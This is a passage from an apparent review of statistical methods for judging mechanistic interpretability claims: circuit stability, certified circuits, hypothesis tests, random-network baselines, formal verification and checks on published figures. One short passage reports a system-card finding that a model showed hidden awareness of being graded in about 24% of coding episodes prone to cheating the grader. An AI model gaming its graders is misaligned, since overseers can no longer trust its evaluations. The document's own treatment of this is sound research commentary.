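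Connections found with one band also helped on the others, even though the circuits seemed specialised for rare or common tokens when judged by their connections. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same band also found different connections that worked equally well. The tests did detect a difference in a separate task designed to make small networks learn two different mechanisms. They had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model, so they could have missed small specialisations.

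The result depended on testing only the connections in the circuit. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection from any component in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 points and hid the differences between circuits. They suggest running discovery several times and keeping the connections found in most runs.

A laboratory therefore needs to report overlap and faithfulness together. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, does this and adds a comparison with random circuits of the same size. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small, the mean overlap across three random seeds was 0.80. Faithfulness was 100% in a patching test but 70% when the toolkit set everything outside the circuit to zero. Another discovery method produced an equally faithful circuit that shared no attention heads with the published one.

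### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use random deletions to guarantee that a component's place in a circuit survives small edits to the dataset. Their procedure works with any discovery method:

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset at random with probability *p*, and find a circuit from the prompts that remain.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component makes it into the circuit.
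3. Include a component if its selection rate is reliably above a threshold *τ*, such as 95%. Exclude it if its rejection rate is reliably above *τ*. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

Suppose somebody then replaces *r* of the prompts. A random deletion removes all *r* of them with probability *p*<sup>r</sup>, and what remains is then exactly what would have remained without the edits. The edits can therefore lower a component's selection rate by at most 1 − *p*<sup>r</sup>. A component that started above *τ* keeps a majority as long as

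$$\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Solving for *r* gives the certified radius, the number of edits that the guarantee covers:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. The same bound holds if somebody adds or removes prompts.

| Deletion rate | Threshold | Certified edits |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 1 |
| 95% | 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 90% | 50 |
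| 99% | 95% | 59 |

For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues use a deletion rate of 60% by default, which is enough to certify a single edit. Raising the threshold would not help, because even unanimous votes can't certify two edits at that rate. Covering 59 edits requires deleting about 99% of the data each time.

The 99.9% confidence level applies jointly to all decisions to include or exclude a component, through a Bonferroni correction. ResNet-101, one of the image classifiers, has 3,840 candidate channels, so the allowed error rate for each decision is about one in 3.8 million, and a component needs about 98% of the 1,000 votes to pass the 95% threshold. The guarantee accounts only for randomness in the deletions, not for how the researchers chose the original dataset.

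The theorem's claim that a component's certified status will not change is also slightly stronger than its proof, which shows only that the component will keep a majority. With 60% deletion, a selection rate of 95% could fall to 55% after one edit. The component would still have a majority, but a second run of the procedure would abstain on it and drop it from the circuit. The theorem gives no guarantee for components on which the first run abstained, so an edit could bring one into the circuit.

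The certified circuits were smaller and often more accurate than the ordinary circuits found by the underlying method. For ResNet-101, Anani and colleagues found a circuit for each of 100 categories, using 50 photographs per category. On the same kind of photographs, the certified circuits reached 95% accuracy with 34% of the channels, while ordinary circuits reached 83% with 70% of the channels. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that most classifiers mislabel, certified circuits reached 94% and ordinary ones 60%. In GPT-2 Small, both kinds of circuit had perfect accuracy on three language tasks, but the certified ones had 38% to 75% fewer connections. On harder versions of those prompts, the largest improvement in accuracy was from 85% to 91%.

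High accuracy here doesn't imply faithfulness. The full ResNet-101 classified only 7% of the ImageNet-A photographs correctly, so a circuit that gets 94% of them right is not reproducing what the model does. The researchers also tested each circuit only on pictures of its own category, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100% on crocodiles. They measured accuracy on ordinary photographs with the same images they used to find the circuits. For GPT-2, they report results for whichever deletion rate and threshold gave the best accuracy on each evaluation set.

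### Why a few edits are not a fresh sample

Repeating a study with new prompts replaces all of them, whereas the certificate for the image circuits covers only one replacement out of 50. For GPT-2, the largest radius is 59 out of 100 prompts, but with 99% deletion the average subsample contains one prompt. About 37% of subsamples (0.99<sup>100</sup>) would contain none, so the votes depend partly on what the software returns for an empty dataset.

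Anani and colleagues also ran the procedure with 40 random seeds, and the image circuits had a mean overlap of 0.973. Each run used the same photographs with different random deletions, so this shows that 1,000 deletions are enough for a repeatable vote, but not how much new photographs would change the circuit. When they looked for circuits again in different image collections, certified circuits usually overlapped more than ordinary ones. This is better evidence about new data, but it comes with no guarantee.

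A second researcher is likely to ask whether a fresh sample of prompts would yield the same connections. A laboratory with a million prompt pairs could get a guarantee by drawing 100 separate random samples of 1,000 pairs and finding a circuit from each. If a connection appears in all 100 circuits, the rule of three implies with 95% confidence that at least 97% of such samples would select it. A Bonferroni correction for all 32,491 connections in GPT-2 Small lowers this bound to 87%. With attribution patching, the whole study would take 200,000 forward passes and 100,000 backward passes. The result would apply only to these million pairs, this discovery method and samples of 1,000.

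### Testing a published circuit

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) asked whether a given circuit has the properties that researchers expect of one, rather than whether another sample would give the same circuit. They tested six circuits, two of which came from networks compiled from known programs. The other four were the Mary and John circuit, a greater-than circuit, an "induction" circuit that continues repeated text, and a circuit that predicts variable names in the documentation of Python functions.

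Three of their tests describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each beat the other about half the time. The test allows the circuit's share of wins to be anywhere from 40% to 60%.
- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the full model does.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit should change its score more than removing a random, presumably useless connection that the researchers have added, in at least 90% of comparisons.

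| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because it is a pass in the main text, but according to the appendix, fewer than half of the circuit's connections were significant. The failures on equivalence were large. The Mary and John circuit beat the full model on 24% of prompts, and the other three did so on 3% to 10%. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the Mary and John circuit, and about half from the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

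The passes are harder to interpret, because having less data makes passing easier. In all three tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit has the ideal property, and the circuit passes if the test does not reject that hypothesis. (A caption in the paper describes a pass as a rejection, but the text and the p-values show the opposite.) For example, a circuit that beat the model on 2 of 10 prompts would pass the equivalence test with a p-value of 0.18, but it would clearly fail if it beat the model on 20 of 100. The induction circuit passed the independence test with only 40 text sequences. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure from the ideal.

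Drug regulators face the same problem when a company claims that a generic drug works as well as the original, and they require the company to prove it. The laboratory can similarly require the whole confidence interval for the circuit's share of wins to lie between 40% and 60%. Even if the true share is exactly half, this would take about 100 prompts, so a small study would fail for lack of data.

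Two more flexible tests already work this way. One of them, the sufficiency test, compares the circuit's faithfulness with that of 100 random circuits, each made by adding random paths from the model's input to its output. The circuit passes if the results show, at a 5% error rate, that it beats at least 90% of all such random circuits. If the true share were exactly 90%, the circuit would win 95 or more of the 100 comparisons 5.8% of the time and 96 or more 2.4% of the time, so it needs at least 96 wins to pass.

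This is a proper sampling guarantee, since a random number generator picks the comparison circuits. Larger comparison circuits make the test harder, because most random circuits as small as the candidate are missing something essential and are easy to beat. The Mary-and-John and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the full model's connections, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits with 30%.

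The other flexible test is whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one. All four circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but the Python circuit failed when they could come from anywhere in the model. On the Mary-and-John and greater-than tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when Shi and colleagues replaced values with those from another prompt, but not when they replaced them with zeros. They therefore warn against judging a circuit by this test alone.

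### Separate prompts for discovery and evaluation

A confidence interval for a circuit's faithfulness can be badly wrong if researchers compute it from the same prompts they used to choose the circuit. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 candidate circuits on the same 100 prompts, and each circuit agrees with the model on exactly 90% of the prompt population. If the circuits' errors are unrelated, the best one will typically agree on about 97 of the 100 prompts. Wilson's 95% interval for that result is 91.5% to 99.0%, which excludes the true rate. On 100 fresh prompts, the same circuit would agree on about 90.

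Discovery methods search far more than 100 candidates, although most of them share connections, which weakens the effect. The remedy is to choose the circuit with one random sample and calculate the interval from another. If the laboratory also has to choose a discovery method or circuit size, it needs a third sample for those decisions. It can then treat the circuit as fixed and use any of the standard intervals or a confidence sequence on the final sample.

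*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes this separation in its rules. Researchers can develop their methods on a public test set, but the leaderboard ranks them on a private one. This matters in a public competition because researchers who keep submitting improved versions are also selecting for methods that happen to do well on the test set.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues entered a competition based on this benchmark (*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, 2025). Across ten samples, they found that scores changed sign between samples for 9.1% of connections on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small, and for 6.5% on a multiple-choice task in Qwen-2.5. They therefore used the bootstrap to filter out unstable connections, and replaced the usual step-by-step selection with an algorithm that picks the best-scoring connected set as a whole.

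They chose their settings on validation sets and reported final results on separate test sets. The table shows how much the combined method improved one of the benchmark's main scores, the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size.

| Model and task | Change on validation set | Change on test set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, Mary and John | +8.4% | +0.6% |
| Qwen-2.5, Mary and John | +14.8% | +10.7% |
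| Gemma-2, Mary and John | 0.0% | −2.9% |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | +8.8% | +3.0% |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | +5.7% | +2.0% |
| Gemma-2, science questions | +4.6% | −1.0% |

The test result was worse than the validation result in all six cases, and the average improvement fell from 7.1% to 2.1%. A drop would be expected because the best settings were chosen on the validation data, though differences between the datasets may also have contributed.

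The bootstrap filter has a statistical flaw as well. For each connection, Nikankin and colleagues calculate the mean score *μ* and standard deviation *σ* across *B* = 10 resamples, then use the interval

$$\mu \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{B}}$$

But *σ* is already an estimate of the standard error, because each resample gives an average over a full-sized dataset. Dividing it by √10 makes the interval less than a third as wide as it should be, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the true average only about 45% of the time. Taking more resamples would shrink the interval towards zero width, even with no new prompts. For example, a connection with a mean of 0.02 and a *σ* of 0.03 gets an interval of 0.001 to 0.039 and counts as reliably positive, but the correct interval is roughly −0.04 to 0.08. The filter can still be useful for ranking connections, and the test results are a fair measure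 of that, but it also keeps connections that are not positive with 95% confidence.

The filter also helps with only some goals. A second score measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the model's. For Qwen-2.5 on the Mary and John task, the filter alone raised this distance from 0.025 to 0.285. The team left the filter out of their method for that score.

Using separate prompts for discovery and evaluation is not enough if the researcher selects the two sets differently. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. The study kept only prompts on which the model succeeded. It drew 500 for discovery from those with a large margin between the right and wrong answers, and used the rest for evaluation. The circuits in all four models passed a faithfulness threshold of 0.85. However, the evaluation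 prompts cover only the model's successes, and they are not quite a random sample even of those, because the 500 discovery prompts all had large margins.

The two samples can also share templates and names. If they share templates, the evaluation doesn't test the circuit on new ones. To support a claim about sentences in general, the laboratory has to keep all prompts from the same template in one sample.

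A researcher who keeps discovery and test prompts separate can still choose the wrong circuit by using the wrong score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran several discovery methods with 30 random seeds per task and 100 discovery prompts per seed, and kept those prompts separate from the validation and test sets. When it compared circuits of equal size from the same method, in some pairs the more faithful circuit, meaning the one whose outputs were closer to the full model's on the validation set, did worse at the task on the test set. For one method, choosing the more faithful circuit in these pairs lowered task performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points when the study replaced everything outside the circuit with zeros.

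## What a narrow interval does not establish

Suppose the laboratory draws its prompts at random, keeps discovery and test prompts separate, and estimates that patching one attention head changes the preferred name on 62% of its million pairs, plus or minus half a percentage point. The laboratory could still be wrong to conclude that the head "identifies the recipient", even if it had tested every pair.

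Statisticians treat these as two separate problems. Estimation is about how precisely the data determine a number, and identification is about whether that number, once known exactly, would answer the question. If a scale only ever weighs two boxes together, no amount of reweighing will reveal the weight of either one. Formally, a statistical model with parameter *θ* is identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of data:

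$$\theta \ne \theta' \;\Rightarrow\; P_\theta \ne P_{\theta'}$$

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) applies the concept of identifiability to explanations of neural networks. The average effect of a patch is identifiable because the researcher has fully specified the network and the intervention. But a network can have several redundant routes to the same output, so the claim that a mechanism is located in a particular component is not identifiable.

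They propose treating an explanation as a parameter to estimate. The researcher first specifies a distribution *μ* of questions about the network (such as what the output would be after a certain patch), a class of permitted explanations (such as all circuits below a certain size), and a measure *D* of the gap between two answers. The expected error of an explanation *e* is then

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\; e\text{'s answer to } q)\right]$$

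Asiaee's intervals estimate a score for one explanation chosen in advance, so an interval can be extremely narrow even when a rival explanation scores exactly as well. A narrow interval therefore does not establish that the task is identifiable, meaning that only one explanation has the lowest error, ignoring differences that the researcher considers harmless.

### Plausible explanations of random networks

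The paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using standard analyses of the time, they found parts of the fish's brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. They had run many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons.

Méloux and his co-authors got a similar result from an untrained version of BERT with random weights. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations for each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) predicted this better than chance. Even random weights turn each word into a consistent pattern of numbers, so a probe can learn that the pattern for "awful" tends to appear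 in negative reviews.

To guard against this, a researcher can run the same analysis on *B* copies of the network with fresh random weights and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

Méloux and colleagues tried this on three probing tasks with 20 random copies each. In the sentiment task, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the random copies. In the part-of-speech task, only the middle layers were. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160M. The final layers did clearly better than the random copies, even though the copies kept the trained model's token embeddings (the input vectors for each token).

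Failing this test is weak evidence that a layer has learned nothing. With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%, so a layer has to beat all 20 to pass at the 5% level. Passing after a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers would take at least 239 copies.

Sparse autoencoders raise the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model explained each feature from its strongest activations, then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in other text activated the feature.

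The scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smaller models. A control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared scored close to chance. Scoring more than 100 features would make each average more precise, but a high average still wouldn't be evidence of learned computation.

The features themselves did differ. Those from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, such as "trainers" or "papers". An explanation like "the word 'papers'" is correct and scores well, but it describes the input more than anything the network has learned. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some still had accurate explanations. Heap and colleagues conclude only that high average scores are not enough to show that autoencoders succeed on trained models. They also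 cite two earlier studies, of one-layer transformers and of models trained on chess, in which trained networks were easier to tell from random ones.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In Gemma-2-2B, their closest baseline scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. On a test of editing facts, such as which country a city is in, the baseline scored 0.73 and the trained autoencoder 0.72.

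This baseline was not fully random, though, because its feature directions started at random but could move during training, as long as their cosine similarity to the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) A direction at that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 to something it has learned, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. In one setting, single features with fixed directions still predicted concepts as well as trained ones, with a score of 0.70. The usual tests are therefore too easy to do well on, but training the autoencoder does have some benefit.

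A test on artificial data gives clearer evidence, because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 features, some much rarer than others, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four reproduced about 71% of the variance in the activations. One recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. Even a very narrow interval around the 71% would therefore not establish how many of the true features an autoencoder had recovered.

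### Two circuits that fit equally well

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a toy network to show how two circuits can explain the same behaviour. The network has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and six components. The first component copies *b*, the second and third copy *a*, the fourth and fifth compute *a* XOR *b* (1 if exactly one input is 1), and the sixth is always 0. The output is 1 if an odd number of components are 1. The second and third components cancel, as do the fourth and fifth, so the output always equals *b*.

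One circuit contains only the first component. Another contains the second and fourth.

| *a* | *b* | First component alone | Second and fourth together | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On one account the network reads *b* directly, and on the other it computes *b* from *a* and *a* XOR *b*. The table covers every possible input, so there is no sampling error and no more data to collect. Intervening on single components doesn't distinguish the two accounts either, because flipping any of the six flips the output. A preference for smaller circuits would select the first account, but that preference comes from the researcher, not the data.

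Trained networks can be just as ambiguous. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then tested every possible circuit. Of these, 85 reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. On average, each had 536 valid interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

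They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network. They found 159 ways to match the algorithms to groups of neurons so that interventions on the algorithm and the network always had the same effect. Both algorithms had such matches.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had exactly one interpretation.

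These totals probably overstate the disagreement. A working circuit will often still work with an inactive neuron added, so many of the 85 could be near-duplicates. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, so a language model, which uses its neurons for far more tasks, might be less ambiguous. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, and nobody can do an exhaustive count for a language model.

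Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute about a method for finding an algorithm's variables inside a network. Critics objected that its interventions could activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent how the network works. Defenders replied that its explanations still predict and control behaviour. Both points can be true. A laboratory that wants to change an output needs only an intervention that works, but one that monitors a component for signs of a dangerous behaviour needs to know that the network can't produce the behaviour by another route.

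### Registering predictions in advance

Competing explanations can sometimes be separated by an experiment for which they predict different results. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, a paper listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a procedure called Predict–Intervene–Validate:

1. **Predict.** Derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register it before generating the test data, and test it on networks that played no part in developing the idea.
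2. **Intervene.** Alter the mechanism, with suitable controls, and check whether larger alterations have larger effects.
3. **Validate.** Test whether the claim itself holds under new conditions, without retuning any settings.

Bugaud tested 15 hypotheses about a mechanism in small recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time and carry a summary forward. Thirteen failed to meet thresholds registered in advance. On 300 new networks, the successful prediction would rank a random positive case above a random negative one 97% of the time. Altering the proposed mechanism disrupted it in all 393 cases, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. By the rule of three, those 160 successes imply a true success rate of at least 98% if the tests are independent random draws from the population in question.

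That population consists of trained networks, so the procedure is hard to apply to the largest models. A researcher can train 300 small networks but usually has only one trained instance of a frontier model to study, and so has to test claims about that model on new prompts or components instead.

Registering a prediction in advance prevents a researcher from choosing a hypothesis to fit the results, but by itself it can't distinguish between mechanisms that would produce the same result. A prediction is most informative when the leading alternative implies a different result.

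### Averages and worst cases

A circuit that agrees with the full model on 99.9% of a million prompt pairs still fails on 1,000 of them. A sample can put an upper bound on how common such failures are, but it can't show that there are none. Formal verification can rule them out within a defined region of inputs by proving a statement about every input in that region.

Hadad and colleagues use it to find circuits for image networks. If *f*<sub>G</sub> is the full network's output, *f*<sub>C</sub> the circuit's output and *Z* the region, they prove that

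$$|f_C(z) - f_G(z)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z$$

The method joins the network and the circuit to a shared input and runs a verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's outputs over a range of inputs. The search starts with the full network, tries removing one component at a time, and makes each removal permanent only if the verifier can prove that the outputs of the network and the circuit stay within *δ* of each other. The table compares this with a version of the search that checks only a few actual images.

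| Images | Components in network | Circuit size, ordinary | Circuit size, verified | Time, ordinary | Time, verified | Ordinary circuits that meet the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.2 seconds | 50 minutes | 46.5% |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes | 27.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.3 seconds | 10 minutes | 19.2% |
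| Airport runways | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes | 9.5% |

The verified circuits all meet the bound and are only slightly larger, but the regions are small. Each circuit's region consists of three pictures and every image that differs from one of them by at most a small amount at each pixel. The proof covers infinitely many images, but it doesn't establish how the circuit behaves on any image outside that region.

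The ordinary search is also a weak comparison because it checked only the three original pictures, not random images from the region. Its pass rate depends on the criterion too. For handwritten digits, the rate rose from 19% to 73% when the criterion required only that the top answer keep half its original lead over the runner-up.

Verification and sampling could work well together. A laboratory could fix one circuit, draw 738 pictures at random, and use the verifier to check whether the circuit is faithful throughout the neighbourhood of each. With the 45-second limit that Hadad and colleagues set for each query, this would take up to about nine hours. If the laboratory counted unfinished queries as failures, it could estimate, to within 5 percentage points, the share of pictures for which the verifier can prove the circuit faithful.

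This approach doesn't yet extend to large language models, partly because verifiers remain limited for state-of-the-art models, as the researchers acknowledge. Text also has no obvious equivalent of a slightly altered pixel, since a slightly altered token embedding doesn't correspond to any prompt a person could type. A proof of faithfulness also doesn't show that a circuit is unique, since both circuits in the toy network are faithful on every input.

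In 2024, Jason Gross and others introduced compact proofs, which use an explanation of how a network works to prove a lower bound on its average accuracy. They worked with small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list. Lists of four numbers from 0 to 63 give about 16.8 million inputs, so a computer can prove the exact accuracy by running the network on all of them. A shorter proof replaces most of those runs with limits on what each part of the network can contribute. Its bound is usually looser, because the proof must allow for the worst case in anything the explanation leaves out. The bound has no sampling error, but it covers only this artificial task.

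### Estimating an average from the network's structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, has a related aim but doesn't require a proof. It wants an algorithm that estimates a network's average behaviour from its structure, at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same compute. If a score has variance *σ*² across inputs, averaging *n* random runs gives a mean squared error of *σ*²/*n*. ARC's algorithm would have to match or beat that error in about the time *n* runs take.

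The algorithm would receive an explanation of the network, written in a formal language and roughly as long as the network's list of parameters. People wouldn't need to understand it. A suitable explanation would have to exist for every possible setting of the weights, including random ones. Sampling makes no use of structure, so ARC expects that a method that matches it even on networks with little structure would beat it on trained networks, which have a lot.

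Suppose an analysis of the weights proves that a circuit can fail only on 1% of the laboratory's prompts, and it in fact fails on a tenth of those, for an overall rate of 0.1%. Drawing 1,000 prompts from only that 1% gives an estimate of the overall rate with about the same variance as a simple random sample of 111,000 prompts. ARC wants to work out the rate without drawing any prompts.

Matching the squared error of sampling can be too easy for rare events. If a failure has a probability of one in a million, 10,000 random runs have a mean squared error of about 10<sup>−10</sup>. Always answering "zero" has a squared error of 10<sup>−12</sup>, 100 times lower, yet provides no information. ARC therefore requires the algorithm to match sampling at every level of precision. The constant answer fails this requirement because sampling becomes more accurate beyond a million runs.

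Another loophole is that the explanation could just contain the right answer. To close it, ARC gives the network a second input, called the context, and chooses it at random after the explanation is fixed. With enough possible contexts, a list of all the answers would exceed the explanation's length limit.

ARC hopes to build the explanation during training, updating it as the weights change, so that nobody has to reverse-engineer the finished network. It has not yet formally defined what makes an explanation "mechanistic". Loosely, the estimate should be deduced from the network's structure rather than obtained by trying inputs.

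Estimating the probability of rare outputs is a natural test for this programme. Wu and Hilton, working at ARC, compared methods for doing this and found that importance sampling beat both extrapolation methods.

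## Checking published claims about the largest models

Six questions help to judge a published percentage about the inside of a large model:

1. Which population of prompts, neurons or training episodes does it describe?
2. Did the researchers draw the sample at random, or choose it themselves?
3. How many independent units does the sample contain, not counting repeated measurements of the same word, template or neuron?
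4. Does the figure have an interval?
5. How many features, layers or thresholds did the researchers try first, and did they then use fresh data?
6. How well does a baseline do, such as a random network, a random direction or a keyword search?

Several recent claims are worth checking this way. Anthropic (2025) describes a method for explaining language models that first finds features and then traces how they interact to produce an output. For each prompt, the method produces a diagram called an attribution graph. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, reports that these graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

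Interpretability results also appear in system cards, the safety reports that AI companies publish with new models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on looking inside the model in Anthropic's November card. According to a summary by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two earlier models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that interpretability tools found hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of cheating the grader.

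Three more claims are about neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A neuron has two poles because its activation can be positive or negative.) *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. The website *Neuron Persona Library* records how Qwen3-8B answered "Who are you?" when each of its neurons was pushed up and down.

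The last claim is about models that describe another model's activations in words. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested whether such a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

The table covers each claim as its headline or summary words it, so the full documents may supply some of the missing details.

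| Claim | Stated | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution graphs: insight on a quarter of prompts | The figure covers prompts the team tried | Number of prompts, selection rule, definition of success |
| System card: hidden awareness in 24% of episodes | Type of training environment | Number of episodes, error rate of the tools |
| Cammarata: 90% of poles have one main job | Model, unit, dependence on thresholds, preliminary status | Number of poles, selection rule, interval |
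| Shone and Dunlap: two concepts at once in 1% of cases or fewer | Unit, and that the cases are a sample | Number of cases and of separate neurons, interval |
| *Neuron Persona Library*: 34,220 personas | Every neuron, one prompt, repeatability check | Accuracy of the labels |
| Torrielli and colleagues: accuracy and calibration | Sample sizes, chance baseline, intervals for calibration | Intervals that treat each secret word as one unit |

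### Success on a quarter of prompts

Publishing a success rate as low as a quarter is good practice, because a reader who saw only the successful case studies would probably guess a much higher rate. But the estimate is given without the number of prompts tested, and its precision depends heavily on that number. If the team succeeded on 10 of 40 random prompts, the 95% Wilson interval would be 14.2% to 40.2%. If it succeeded on 100 of 400, the interval would be 21.0% to 29.5%.

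Neither interval applies if the researchers chose the prompts themselves, as the phrase "prompts we've tried" suggests. The direction of the bias is hard to guess, because researchers might favour prompts they expect to work, which would raise the success rate, or puzzling ones, which would lower it. "Satisfying insight" is also a judgement, made here by the people who developed the method.

A better study would draw 400 prompts at random from a declared file and define success before producing any graphs. People outside the team would then judge the graphs, mixed with graphs from a randomised model. If the judges found satisfying insight in a tenth of the randomised model's graphs, the method's real success rate would be below 25%.

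### Neurons with one job

The 90% in Cammarata's essay comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata asks readers to treat it as a broad indication. Those audits classed another 7% of poles as having two related jobs and left 2% to 4% not yet understood. The result depends on how many weak activations the researcher counts and on what the researcher considers one job. In relatively small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations.

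The sampling part of this uncertainty would be easy to reduce. By the normal approximation, 865 random poles are enough to estimate a share near 90% to within 2 points. Choosing the threshold for weak activations is harder, and the choice could easily change the result by more than 2 points. It would help to report the share at several thresholds, using the same random poles for each.

The essay contrasts its estimate with that of an earlier OpenAI project, started by Cammarata, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the definition of success all changed between the two, so the gap doesn't measure how much more interpretable newer models are. A comparison within one model is more useful. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), includes baselines that use random directions.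 Neurons in BERT did no better than such a baseline.

The 1% figure from Shone and Dunlap does not confirm Cammarata's 90%, because Cammarata counts the jobs a pole has across many inputs, while Shone and Dunlap count the concepts a neuron contributes in a single case. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, promotes the word "John" on a prompt about password-cracking software (John the Ripper) and also on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. A neuron with ten unrelated jobs would never fail Shone and Dunlap's test if it did only one job at a time.

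The number of cases matters here too. One failure in 100 random cases gives an exact 95% interval with an upper limit of 5.4%, while ten failures in 1,000 give an interval of 0.5% to 1.8%. If many of the cases came from the same few neurons, the interval should be wider.

For a claim about neural networks in general, the unit is the model, and a million neurons from one model are a single observation. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that the sparsity results of Tigges and colleagues all come from one model. In that model, keeping only the most active 7.8% of the neurons in the parts it selects for each token raised its loss by 2.9%. inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about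 twentyfold. Whether larger models look cleaner therefore depends on whether one counts the share or the number. (This is a test of how many neurons a model needs, not of how many jobs each one has.)

The choice of prompts also limits these claims. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that an original aim of interpretability research was to anticipate bad behaviour in situations nobody had foreseen. But a neuron could have one clear function on ordinary text and another on a kind of prompt missing from the sample.

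### When the labels are wrong

Most of these percentages depend on a tool, a person or another model to classify each case. If the classifier makes mistakes, a larger sample will not correct them. Suppose it flags a share *s* of the true cases and a share *f* of the others. If the true rate is *p*, the share it flags is

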